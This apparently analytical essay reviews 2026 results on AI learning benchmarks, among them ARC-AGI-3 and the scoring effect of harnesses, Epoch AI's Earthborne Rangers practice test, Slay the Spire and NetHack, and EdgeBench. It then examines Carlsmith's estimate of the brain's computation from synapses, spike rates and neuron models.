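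Newer models' scores changed little until the summer. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July. Two weeks later, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% and completed five public games that no model had beaten (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). ARC Prize had time to test it at only one effort setting, one step below the highest it used on the older ARC benchmarks.

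GPT-6 Astra followed in September. ARC Prize ran it with two harnesses. It scored 62.7% with the standard one and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which uses OpenAI's own way of managing the model's memory. Later models have had a similar gap between the two. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table that runs to 20 November 2026, prints a single score per model without naming the harness. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives several of the standard scores that are missing from it. Put together, the two sources look like this:

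| Model | Release | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | before launch | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

(The 97.7% for Fable 5.2 comes from the table that doesn't name the harness. It is presumably a provider's-harness score, since the standard one gave 81.2%.)

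Some recent models still play these games poorly. Grok 4.7 scored 10% in September, and Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.4% in October, no better than the models at launch.

Astra's move counts are more striking than its score, because the score is capped and doesn't show how far Astra beat the median successful tester. In the run that scored 98.6%, with the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra needed fewer moves than that baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The 99.9% score came from a run two effort settings below the maximum.

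Leading language models tend to fail a level until they have worked out how it behaves, and then finish it in about as many moves as people do. Before launch, ARC Prize had expected that a model that could solve a game would still need many more moves than a person to explore it. This turned out to be true of brute-force programs.

Astra's notes give some idea of how it worked out the rules. It used its own shorthand to record where objects were, what each control did and which changes to make in which order. One plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the numbers after the verbs refer to coloured mechanisms. In a separate run with a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and execute code, Astra built a small code library for a maze game with guards. It first wrote a program to find routes, then added the rules of combat, then modelled the guards' patrols. It used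 another program to check its predictions against what happened on the screen.

This is close to EMPA's method of writing down rules, testing them against events and planning with them. Unlike EMPA, Astra was not given a vocabulary for describing games. Critics had doubted that people could learn much about neural networks from the EMPA result, and Astra's notes are fairly good evidence that a neural network can acquire usable concepts for describing games during training. The notes are weaker evidence about how Astra chose its moves, since they may leave out much of what its network computes.

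### What the harness changed

The standard harness gives every model the same short prompt and interface, with no tools. After each move, it carries the model's visible reply over to the next turn. OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly and found two ways this setup caused the model to lose earlier information.

First, GPT-5.6 does most of its reasoning in private text, separate from its reply, and the harness deleted that text after every move. The model still had its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to interpret the game again each turn. Second, the harness dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history could hold at most about 42 past screens, while a late level can take a person 50 moves.

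OpenAI's harness kept the model's private reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages. These changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The model also spent less time thinking before each move. In one game, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's harness, while no leading model on ARC Prize's leaderboard had completed any level beyond the first.

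As The Decoder reported, OpenAI presented this as beating Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. The comparison is shaky because Opus 5's score comes from the semi-private games, which are harder. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones with the same harness.

The same problem came up again on a larger scale with Astra. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that many reports, including one on the same website, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% even though the two models used different harnesses. Constantin also notes that with its reasoning turned off, Astra scored 96.7% using the Provider Adapter, well above its best score with the standard harness.

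Constantin is right about the comparison, but the title goes too far. Both the model and the harness made a large difference. With the same standard harness, Astra scored eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol. Even with retained reasoning and compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% on the easier games, while Astra got 99.9% on the harder ones.

The full results for Astra show how much the standard harness interferes with reasoning:

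| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort hardly affects results with the Provider Adapter but affects them a lot with the standard harness, where Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with a little. ARC Prize doesn't offer an explanation. One possibility is that a model with its private reasoning turned off works through more of the problem in its visible reply, which the standard harness keeps.

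In a reply to OpenAI quoted by The Decoder, Chollet said that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", which he finds acceptable if the settings and costs are clearly reported. ARC Prize now publishes both scores. It keeps the standard harness because a shared interface is the fairest way to compare different companies' models, and because it thinks a future general intelligence should be able to handle those conditions.

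The Provider Adapter seems the better match for a comparison with people, because the human testers could remember their reasoning from one key press to the next. The adapter also contains nothing specific to these games, since OpenAI uses the same two settings in its ordinary products.

Harnesses designed for the benchmark can raise scores substantially. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe one called Schema in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Schema makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against past moves and use it to plan. It reached 99% on the public games in July with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, without changing either model's parameters. Part of that score came from having the second model play every game on which the first scored below 80, and counting the better of the two scores. NVIDIA (2026) reported in August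 that its own agent system had raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%.

ARC Prize leaves such systems off its official leaderboard because part of their intelligence comes from their designers. Its paper describes a wider test of the Duke harness, whose makers had seen only three of the public games. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it, but on another game it scored 0% both times. At least with that model, a strategy designed around a few games did not work on all the others.

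Smaller models can also score well with enough engineering. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry to the 2026 contest that ran an openly available model on a single graphics card for nine hours and scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard. The agents tried short batches of moves and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. The test games did not change the model's parameters, so everything the agents learned about a game was in the model's input or in those files.

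### How fair is the comparison with people?

The baseline for a level leaves out everyone who failed it. This favors the human side in one sense, because "humans score 100%" describes only the people who succeeded, but it also makes the baseline harder for a model to beat. On 15 of the 25 public games, fewer than half of the testers finished, so if the failures counted, the median tester on those games would have no move count for the last level. Astra therefore beat a player who was better than typical on the late levels, and leaving out the failures can't explain its advantage.

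The baselines for late levels are noisy. Only two people finished sp80, for example, so the baseline for its last level is the slower player's result. One unusual player can shift such a baseline considerably, but has much less effect on an average over many games.

People who failed a game were not always unable to work it out. Unsuccessful attempts had a median length of 5.9 minutes, well short of the 20 minutes after which testers were asked to stop, so many people must have given up early. Testers received a fixed fee of $115 to $140 plus $5 for each game they finished, and some moved on quickly from hard games to look for easier ones, which a model has no reason to do. ARC Prize removed the sessions in which people did this most obviously.

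The payments also affect how to read the 51.7%. People got a bonus for finishing games, so they could earn more in their 90 minutes by working quickly. Pressing a key to see what happens is usually quicker than working it out in advance, which gave them a reason to use more moves and think less. A model could think at length before each move with no effect on its score. Neither the people nor the models knew that moves would count, since ARC Prize gave both the same instructions and OpenAI confirms that the models don't know how they will be scored. Some testers did restart a level after solving it, to find a shorter solution. Paying people for each move saved, with no time limit, would show how much of Astra's lead comes from this difference. My guess is that some of it does, but not all.

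Astra also had memory aids that the testers lacked. The testers had no scratch pad and could not run code. Astra could not run code either in the runs behind its official scores, but a language model's input works like a scratch pad. The model receives each screen as text, with an exact value for every cell, and can look back at earlier screens and its own reasoning. A person sees a picture and has to remember it. On the other hand, people take in shapes and movement at a glance, while a model has to reconstruct them from 4,096 values. ARC Prize raises the issue of tools only for the PRO-LONG run, whose results it attributes to the model and its tools together. Some of the same caution should apply to the notes.

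The hardest objection to settle is that the models may have practised on similar games. Keeping the test games private prevents models from memorising them, apart from a small risk of leaks when ARC Prize sends the semi-private games to a company's servers. But a company could still generate thousands of similar games and train a model on those. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, by accident or on purpose. Its best evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 correctly named the colours in a puzzle, although the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC.

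ARC Prize gave the private games in ARC-AGI-3 mechanics that rarely appear in the public ones, to make training on the public games less useful. We can't tell from the scores alone whether this worked. On the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 83.9% and Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scores 81.7%. On ARC-AGI-3 they score 72.4% and 2.6%. Training on games could explain the gap, but so could a difference in harness or practice at other long tasks in which a model must keep track of its own work.

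ARC Prize describes Astra's result as meaningful progress but does not claim that the model is a general intelligence, since the games are small and predictable and have fixed goals. If Astra did train on lookalike games, it would still have solved games it had never seen in fewer moves than the baseline, but much of what it knew about solving them would have come from practice that the benchmark doesn't count.

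## Language models practising one game many times

An ARC-AGI-3 game takes minutes, and most of the difficulty is working out the rules. Many longer games come with written rules, and the hard part is playing well. It can take dozens of games to learn which cards are worth having or when to take a risk, partly because players sometimes win by luck after a bad decision. A language model also has to remember what it learns over far more play than fits in its input. So a model that solves short puzzles in fewer moves than people might not get better at one game over 30 hours.

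Sample efficiency, as defined so far, can hide whether a player learns from practice. Suppose a model scores 12 points in its first game and 12 in its tenth, while a person goes from 4 to 11. If the target is 10 points, the model is far more sample-efficient, because it reaches the target in one game and the person needs nearly ten. But only the person has learned from practice. To show this difference, an experimenter has to report the first attempt and the later improvement separately.

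### Ten playthroughs of an obscure card game

*Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, describes a benchmark meant to measure how much language models improve at a game with practice. Each model plays the same board game ten times, and only the last two playthroughs count towards its score. The models are told this, so they can use the first eight to explore.

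In Earthborne Rangers, the player explores a wilderness, gets past obstacles and creatures, and completes missions. The researchers chose it because few people play it, so models are unlikely to have memorised good strategies in training. It also consists almost entirely of cards, so a model that is bad at interpreting images can still do well. The benchmark covers the first five in-game days of a 20- to 25-day campaign. An experienced person needs two to four hours to play them, and mastering the game can take dozens of playthroughs.

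The score is the number of objectives completed, out of 21. The objectives are missions, rewards and notable events, which the player has to discover. A model gets the rulebook, a map, a tool for looking up cards and a folder for notes. Its context is normally compacted into a summary at 250,000 tokens, which happens several times in a single playthrough. By the tenth playthrough, the only information available to a model about the first is what it wrote in its notes and what remains after many rounds of summarising.

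Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) gave the first results in July. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each played up to 30 times, and their scores stayed roughly flat, far below the 20 objectives that one experienced player had completed. The researchers roughly guessed that new human players would complete between 0 and 8 objectives the first time, mostly towards the lower end, and that the models did better than many of them. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 outscored models from a year earlier, but only because they started higher.

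The models' main tactical weakness was fatigue, the game's version of damage. Each point of fatigue removes a card from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out:

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.6 | 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | 5.3 |

These figures fit a simple formula, in which a 24-card deck loses one card a round in normal play and one more for each point of fatigue:

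rounds per day = 24 / (1 + fatigue per round)

Halving their fatigue would therefore have given the models about 50% more rounds to complete objectives. They could have learned to do this by dealing with threatening creatures before pursuing a mission, but their fatigue stayed closer to that of random play than to the expert's.

The models also explored little. Before each playthrough, the player builds a deck, and the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst. The three main choices alone give 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 types of deck. Models used their most common type in 50% to 100% of their practice playthroughs, and Opus 4.8 tried only a quarter or a fifth as many decks as its predecessor Opus 4.1. Gemini 3.1 Pro rushed through four of its practice playthroughs to reach the scored ones sooner.

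Poor notes were only part of the problem. When Epoch AI gave the models a strategy guide with everything an experienced player could think of, they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. A later guide with explicit step-by-step instructions helped more. In a few informal trials, letting models run code or giving them the harnesses that programmers use made no significant difference. Epoch AI had run each model only one to three times, so it could have missed a small effect of practice.

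### The human study

Between 15 July and 15 August 2026, Epoch AI had people play under nearly the same conditions. It recruited 15 participants from the benchmark creators' personal and professional networks and excluded two who dropped out early. The other 13 used a text interface built on the same game engine and had the same information as the models.

Participants earned $30 an hour for up to 60 hours. (At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, 60 hours of brain activity would be about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.) A final score of at least 10 objectives earned a 25% bonus, and a score of at least 15 earned another 25%. The researchers labelled these thresholds "better than AI" and "expert performance". People could play ten times, like the models, or stop earlier if they declared in advance that their next two playthroughs would be the ones scored.

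The best participant completed all 21 objectives. Epoch AI has since removed the other detailed results from the benchmark's page, keeping only the top and average scores as lines on its charts. It reports that since the release of GPT-6 Astra, the leading models have on average scored above the median participant and have occasionally matched the best participant.

These 13 people knew the benchmark's creators, directly or through someone else, and were willing to spend weeks on a difficult board game. Some had played Earthborne Rangers before, which would have raised their first scores and left them less to learn. Their average is therefore weak evidence of how quickly a typical beginner improves.

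Measuring improvement in people and models also takes different methods. A model can start afresh as often as the experimenter likes, so the researchers run it twice under different conditions:

model's learning score = best of the last two playthroughs in a ten-playthrough run − best of two in a separate run of only two

In the short run, they tell the model to score as high as it can immediately. A person who has learned the game can't go back to being a beginner, so the human version uses a single run:

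person's learning score = best of the last two playthroughs − best of the first two

A hypothetical person who completes 5 objectives early on and 13 at the end has a learning score of 8. But if they knew that the early playthroughs didn't count, they may have spent them trying things out. If told to do their best from the start, they might have completed 7 early on. Their learning score, measured the way a model's is, would then be only 6.

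Epoch AI acknowledges that its method may inflate the human scores but expects the effect to be small. The game is hard enough that first scores would be low anyway, and a review of the play records found nobody treating early playthroughs as throwaway. The review doesn't rule out people trying an unusual deck to see what it could do, which is sensible when the score doesn't count. Also scoring models the human way, from the first and last two playthroughs of the same run, would reduce the mismatch, because both scores would then reflect any points lost to early exploration.

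### One powerful card

The results changed abruptly when GPT-6 Astra arrived in September. According to *Benjamin Ou*, Epoch AI's page listing the benchmark researcher's reports, Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting a single overpowered card, which let it bypass much of the game's travel and fatigue management. Earlier models had used the same card but had not exploited it as fully.

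On 22 September, the researchers banned the card. They accepted that using it was legitimate but wanted to measure learning across the whole game, rather than whether a model can find "one weird trick". They reran GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 without it. Older models keep their original scores, because in tests on several leading models the ban made no significant difference to any except Astra.

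The ban makes sense for comparing models but complicates the comparison with people. The top human participant had also exploited the card, and the human study ended before the ban. A recent model that plays without the card is therefore compared with a 21 that a person reached using it. It is also unclear whether Astra made its discovery through practice. A model can look up cards before it plays, so a strong reasoner might spot the combination on the first day.

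The learning scores are better evidence on that question. In July, they were indistinguishable from zero or negative. Some models did no better with eight practice playthroughs than with none, and others did worse. By October, Epoch AI reported that Claude Opus 5.5 completed 5 more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two in one experimental setting, and that other leading models gained 2 to 3.

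In the later *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. This seems to conflict with Opus 5.5's earlier gain of 5 objectives, unless that gain depended on the particular setting. Either way, the July finding is out of date. If the human learning scores are inflated, the remaining gap between people and models is also smaller than it looks.

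### What the audit criticised

Epoch AI paid an independent auditor, Generality Labs, to review the first version of the benchmark in July. The auditor praised the game as a test but concluded that the setup under-elicits learning, meaning that models might learn more under better conditions. Agents left contradictions in their notes and recorded anecdotes instead of long-term strategy. They also had no warning before a compaction, which could come in the middle of a game.

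The auditor suggested making agents reorganise their notes regularly, warning them about compactions, and timing compactions to fall between playthroughs. Epoch AI declined all three because it considers managing their own notes and coping with interruptions part of the ability it wants to measure. It tried longer runs of 18 playthroughs but dropped them when the extra practice had little effect. It also kept each company's own compaction method instead of imposing a common one, because people would use the companies' methods in practice.

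The two sides mostly disagree about what to measure. The auditor is right if the goal is to measure how much a model could learn from ten playthroughs, and Epoch AI agrees that its benchmark probably doesn't find that upper limit. But helping a model with its notes would spoil a test of how much it learns on its own.

Memory settings matter. In August, triggering compaction at 250,000 tokens instead of at about 90% of the model's maximum input raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points, or 2.8 objectives, and lowered Claude Fable 5's by 11.9 points, or 2.5 objectives. Those effects are as large as most of the gains from practice in October. A flat curve in July was therefore good evidence that the models did not learn with the settings used then, but weak evidence that the models themselves could not learn.

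### Games with a large literature

Slay the Spire, a deck-building video game, is a useful contrast because people have been writing about it for nearly a decade. In *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel*, Chen (2026), with Benjamin Ou, reported on SpireClimb, a benchmark in which models play the game through its ordinary screen. Mantell and Stewart (2026) summarise the results in *The Epoch Brief*. Within six months, the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of runs at the easiest difficulty, with Astra winning 98%.

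That rise came from newer generations of models, not from one model practising. At the hardest difficulty, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% of runs and Astra 17%, while the other models won almost none. Top human players win an estimated 85%. Those players have practised for years, so the gap doesn't show whether humans or models would learn faster from the same number of games.

To check how much the models' scores depended on what they had read, the researchers also used Slay the Spire 2, which came out in 2026. Astra won 35% of runs at its hardest difficulty, but that setting is easier than the original's, and top players win about 95% of runs on it. Whether Astra did worse relative to top players on the newer game depends on the measure. Top players' win rate is 5 times Astra's on the original and 2.7 times on the sequel, but their odds of winning (wins divided by losses) rise from about 28 times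 Astra's to 35 times. Mantell and Stewart conclude that the top models' success didn't come *solely* from prior knowledge, and the numbers don't support a stronger conclusion.

A program without any such reading needs an enormous amount of practice. *Amber Eye*, by 8e9f, describes an engine that started with almost no knowledge of Slay the Spire and trained for about a month on a desktop computer. It then won 90 of 100 games at the hardest difficulty with one of the game's characters, about as often as top players win. Its training took 13.8 million games, which would take a person about 4,700 years at one game an hour, eight hours a day.

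NetHack, a decades-old dungeon game in which death is permanent, is even better documented. Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, reports that Astra won on its third attempt in September, after 37,140 turns, apparently the first recorded win by a language-model agent. Astra had written its own harness and could consult outside references, including the game's source code. It nearly won on its first attempt, which suggests that it relied heavily on what it already knew or could look up. Three attempts are too few to show how much it learned from losing.

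### Twelve hours of feedback

*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's research team Seed, measures improvement over much longer sessions. It has 134 tasks, mostly in science, programming and office work, and eight of them are games, including NetHack. The games generate new situations each time, and proficient people typically need tens of hours to master them. Models work on each task for 12 hours, with three independent runs per task. The scores below run from 0 to 100, and the first three columns of figures average over all the tasks:

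| Model | After 2 hours | After 12 hours | Gain | Games only, 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 51.3 | 12.3 | 39.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 48.4 | 11.6 | 39.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 39.3 | 9.6 | 29.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 37.4 | 11.4 | 29.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 31.0 | 7.7 | 16.9 |

Models with higher final scores don't always improve more. GLM-5.1 finished below GPT-5.4 but gained more in the last ten hours. Most models had reached about three-quarters of their final score after two hours.

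The averaged curves closely follow the formula

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

where S(t) is the best score so far after time t, S_max is the ceiling that the curve approaches, t_mid is the time at which it reaches half of that ceiling, and β sets how steeply it rises. The fit describes averages over many tasks. On a single task or game, scores may stall for hours and then jump, so the formula can't predict when a particular model will get better at NetHack.

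A "best score so far" also rises with repeated attempts, even without any learning. If each independent attempt has a 20% chance of reaching some score, the chance that at least one of six does so is 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74%. To separate learning from luck, the researchers gave Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks, either as one continuous run or as six two-hour runs that each started from scratch. It averaged 43.0 in the continuous run and 36.1 in the best of the six shorter runs.

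This seems to contradict Epoch AI's finding, in the same month, that Opus 4.8 did not learn from experience, but the tests differed in two ways. First, the continuous run kept the model's files as well as its knowledge. On a programming task, a model can build on a half-finished program without getting better at programming, and a two-hour limit may be too short to finish. A new playthrough of Earthborne Rangers starts from the beginning, so a player keeps only what it has learned. Second, the models in *EdgeBench* received feedback more often. In one science task, an agent submitted 224 attempts in 12 hours, of which only 27 meaningfully improved its best score, whereas a player of Earthborne Rangers gets ten tries in total.

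To compare how fast different models improve, the ByteDance team picked 18 tasks on which the models did about equally badly at the first attempt, averaging about 7 points, and measured each model's gain over two hours. GPT-5.5 (April 2026) gained roughly eight times as much as GPT-5-Codex (September 2025), and the team estimates that the gain doubles about every three months among the leading models. A larger share of the newer models' attempts beat their previous best, so their improvement did not come only from making more attempts.

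Comparing models from equal starting scores is better than comparing their final scores, but it doesn't make the models equal in prior knowledge. For example, two people may die equally early in their first game of NetHack, but if only one has read the guidebook, that person will understand much sooner what went wrong.

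## Estimating the brain's computation from its neurons and synapses

Comparing a person's computation with a model's requires an estimate of the brain's computation per second. The Planned Obsolescence post uses 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale of Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for the funder Open Philanthropy and calls the numbers back-of-the-envelope calculations.

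### What "enough" means

Carlsmith estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to perform any cognitive task that the human brain can. A task here means turning inputs into outputs, such as reading a description of a difficult software problem and producing working code within an hour. It doesn't matter how the computer produces the output or whether it is conscious.

This differs from asking how many operations the brain performs, or the fewest that any algorithm would need. Carlsmith compares it to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge over the river is made of steel. You could work out how many bricks would do the same job as the steel, say 100,000, and conclude that 100,000 bricks are enough, though a cleverer design might need far fewer. It makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to unless you say what you want to know.

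The rate F has to cover everything a brain can do, including learning new skills, so it may be more than enough for pressing keys in a puzzle game. For other tasks, F may be close to the minimum needed. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Carlsmith, expects that for at least some tasks the brain's method is nearly as efficient as possible and uses most of the brain, though Carlsmith did not investigate this.

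### Three factors

The main calculation multiplies three numbers:

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOP per spike

| Factor | Low | High | High / low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ | 10 |
| Spikes per second at each synapse | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| FLOP per arriving spike | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Product (FLOP/s) | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ | 10,000 |

Of the four factors of ten in the range, two come from the FLOP per spike and one each from the counts of synapses and spikes. Even perfect counts would leave a hundredfold uncertainty.

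The low end of the range requires all three factors to be at their lowest values, and the high end requires all three to be at their highest. If the factors were independent and each were uniformly distributed over its range on a logarithmic scale, 90% of the products would fall between about 7 × 10¹³ and 1.4 × 10¹⁶. But Carlsmith does not offer these ranges as probability distributions, and the true value of a factor could lie outside its range. He thinks it is more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform the brain's tasks, and puts the chance that they require more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%.

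The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Most estimates give the average neuron between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses, or roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ in total. Synapses are hard to count because only an electron microscope can show them and they begin to decay soon after death.

The upper figure is probably too high. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Steven Byrnes points out that the cells known to have thousands of synapses are the pyramidal cells of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and that many neurons are other kinds. Carlsmith's own figures support this point. About 69 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement, and most of those have comparatively few synapses. For the brain to have 10¹⁵ synapses, the other 17 billion neurons would need almost 60,000 each.

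Recordings from living brains usually show neurons firing between 0.01 and 10 times a second. The true average could be lower than recordings suggest, because they may miss neurons that rarely fire, which by one estimate make up over 90% of the cat's primary visual cortex. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and several older estimates of the brain's computation used 100 as the average.

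The best evidence for a low average firing rate comes from the brain's energy use. Lennie (2003), the source Carlsmith gives most weight here, used the energy needed for a spike to estimate an average of 0.16 spikes per second in the cortex. When Lennie deliberately chose values that made the energy per spike low, the estimate rose only to 0.94. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. The experts Carlsmith interviewed tended to assume 1 to 10 spikes per second, and an average of 10 would raise the top of the range to 10¹⁸.

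AI Impacts' *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* estimates the product of the first two factors at between 1.8 × 10¹³ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ signals crossing synapses each second. Carlsmith's figures give a similar range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵. This agreement provides less support than independent estimates would, because Carlsmith draws on AI Impacts' estimates of 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses and 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, and multiplying these gives exactly the AI Impacts range.

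**FLOP per spike.** An arriving spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. A program can represent this with one addition and no multiplication, because a spike either arrives or doesn't. The addition can be less precise than a standard FLOP, which uses 32 bits. Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits would be enough, since most of the estimates he found put the information stored in a synapse's strength at about five bits or fewer.

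The high value of 100 is a safety margin rather than an experimental result. Sarpeshkar (2010) budgets 40 FLOP for how the receiving cell's voltage changes as its channels open and close over some milliseconds after a spike arrives. Carlsmith covers those 40 and leaves room for things he may have missed. One possibility is randomness, since a spike may fail to release any chemical signal, with odds that vary from synapse to synapse. Drawing a random number takes little compute, but at least one of Carlsmith's experts thought the brain might control this randomness in complicated ways.

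The assumption that a synapse needs no computation while no spike is arriving matters more than any of the three factors. Many brain simulations update every synapse at every time step. With steps of one millisecond and one FLOP per step, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Carlsmith regards the computation wasted on idle synapses as an engineering problem, which seems reasonable for a synapse whose strength isn't changing but is less obvious during learning.

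### Deciding when to fire

A program must also work out when each neuron fires. The brain has at least 1,000 times as many synapses as neurons, but a typical synapse receives a spike only once every one to ten seconds, while the program may have to check each neuron every millisecond. The neurons may therefore require roughly as much computation as the synapses.

The cost depends on how detailed a model of the neuron one needs:

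| Model of one neuron | FLOP per step | Length of step | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial network | 1 | 10 ms | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich model | 13 | 1 ms | about 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model | 120 | 0.1 ms | about 10¹⁷ |

The Izhikevich model uses two short equations to reproduce many of the firing patterns seen in real neurons. The Hodgkin–Huxley model simulates the separate electric currents through the cell's membrane. Carlsmith thinks this second model is more detailed than the brain's tasks require, and expects that many computational neuroscientists would agree.

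The costs of firing and of synaptic signals therefore have the same range, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, but one doesn't corroborate the other. Carlsmith explains that he started from one FLOP per spike, added a margin of 10 to 100, and noted which more complicated models that would cover. (Strictly, one should add the budgets together, but he considers the ranges too rough for that to mean anything.)

Simple models of neurons predict real ones fairly well in some experiments. Song and colleagues (2007) predicted the output of one region of the rat hippocampus during a memory task with about 95% accuracy. Naud and Gerstner (2012) reviewed tests on neurons in a dish and found that simplified models reproduced 60% to 82% of the predictable spikes in pyramidal cells. But those tests injected current straight into the cell body, which bypassed any processing in the branches where most signals arrive.

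Researchers also don't know how accurate a model needs to be. Carlsmith points out that a model might predict the volume and turn-taking of a conversation without being able to produce a meaningful sentence. A full simulation of a simple animal would be better evidence. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their wiring since 1986. But when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm in a wide range of situations. Lack of computing power did not seem to be the main obstacle.

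### What could raise the estimate

A neuron receives most of its signals through branches called dendrites. Dendrites can produce their own spikes, although simple models treat them as passive wires. In one set of recordings from living animals, dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as the cell body.

Simulating the computation in a neuron's branches need not take many more FLOP. A model neuron that adds up 1,000 inputs and applies a threshold-like function to the total takes 1,010 FLOP, assuming 1 FLOP per addition and 10 per function. If ten branches instead each add up 100 inputs and apply their own function, and the cell body then adds the ten results and applies a final function, the total is 1,120 FLOP, or 11% more. The neuron can then respond to combinations of inputs that a single sum would not distinguish.

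Dendrites branch like a tree, so a neuron can't have more of these local functions than it has inputs. This limits the increase in computation to about elevenfold, but only if the program was already processing every input at every step. If it was processing only spikes and now has to evaluate 100 branches every millisecond, the computation could increase a hundredfold.

The main evidence for a far higher figure comes from Beniaguev and colleagues, who measured how large an artificial network has to be to imitate a detailed computer simulation of one neuron, a pyramidal cell from the fifth layer of the cortex. They sent random spikes to the simulated cell's synapses and trained networks to predict its voltage and spikes, millisecond by millisecond. In their 2020 preprint, a network needed seven layers of 128 channels to match the cell well. Their 2021 paper gives a range of five to eight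 layers.

Most of this complexity came from the NMDA receptor, whose effect depends on the voltage already in the dendrite. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed its contribution, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

Carlsmith worked out the cost of the seven-layer network, and the lead author told him the result looked about right. For every millisecond of activity, the first layer needs

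1,278 inputs × 35 time steps × 128 channels ≈ 5.7 million

multiplications, each followed by an addition. The other six layers need

6 × 128 × 35 × 128 ≈ 3.4 million.

Rounded up, that is 10 million multiply-and-add pairs per millisecond, or 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, for one neuron. For 10¹¹ neurons, the total is 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range.

That total treats every neuron in the brain as a large pyramidal cell. Counting only the 17 billion neurons outside the cerebellum reduces it to about 3 × 10²⁰. Few synapses receive a spike in any given millisecond, so most of the inputs are zero and a better program could skip nearly all the multiplications in the first layer. With both corrections, the total is still above 10²⁰.

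The more serious doubt is whether the size of a network that imitates a neuron measures the useful work the neuron does. Carlsmith remarks that predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, but that doesn't mean a hurricane can do what a supercomputer does. The network also had to match voltages and individual spikes very precisely, which the brain's tasks may not require, and Beniaguev and colleagues think a smaller network would probably be enough. They proposed a good test, which is to teach a real neuron something this kind of network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the high figure, but Christiano was very sceptical that the test would succeed.

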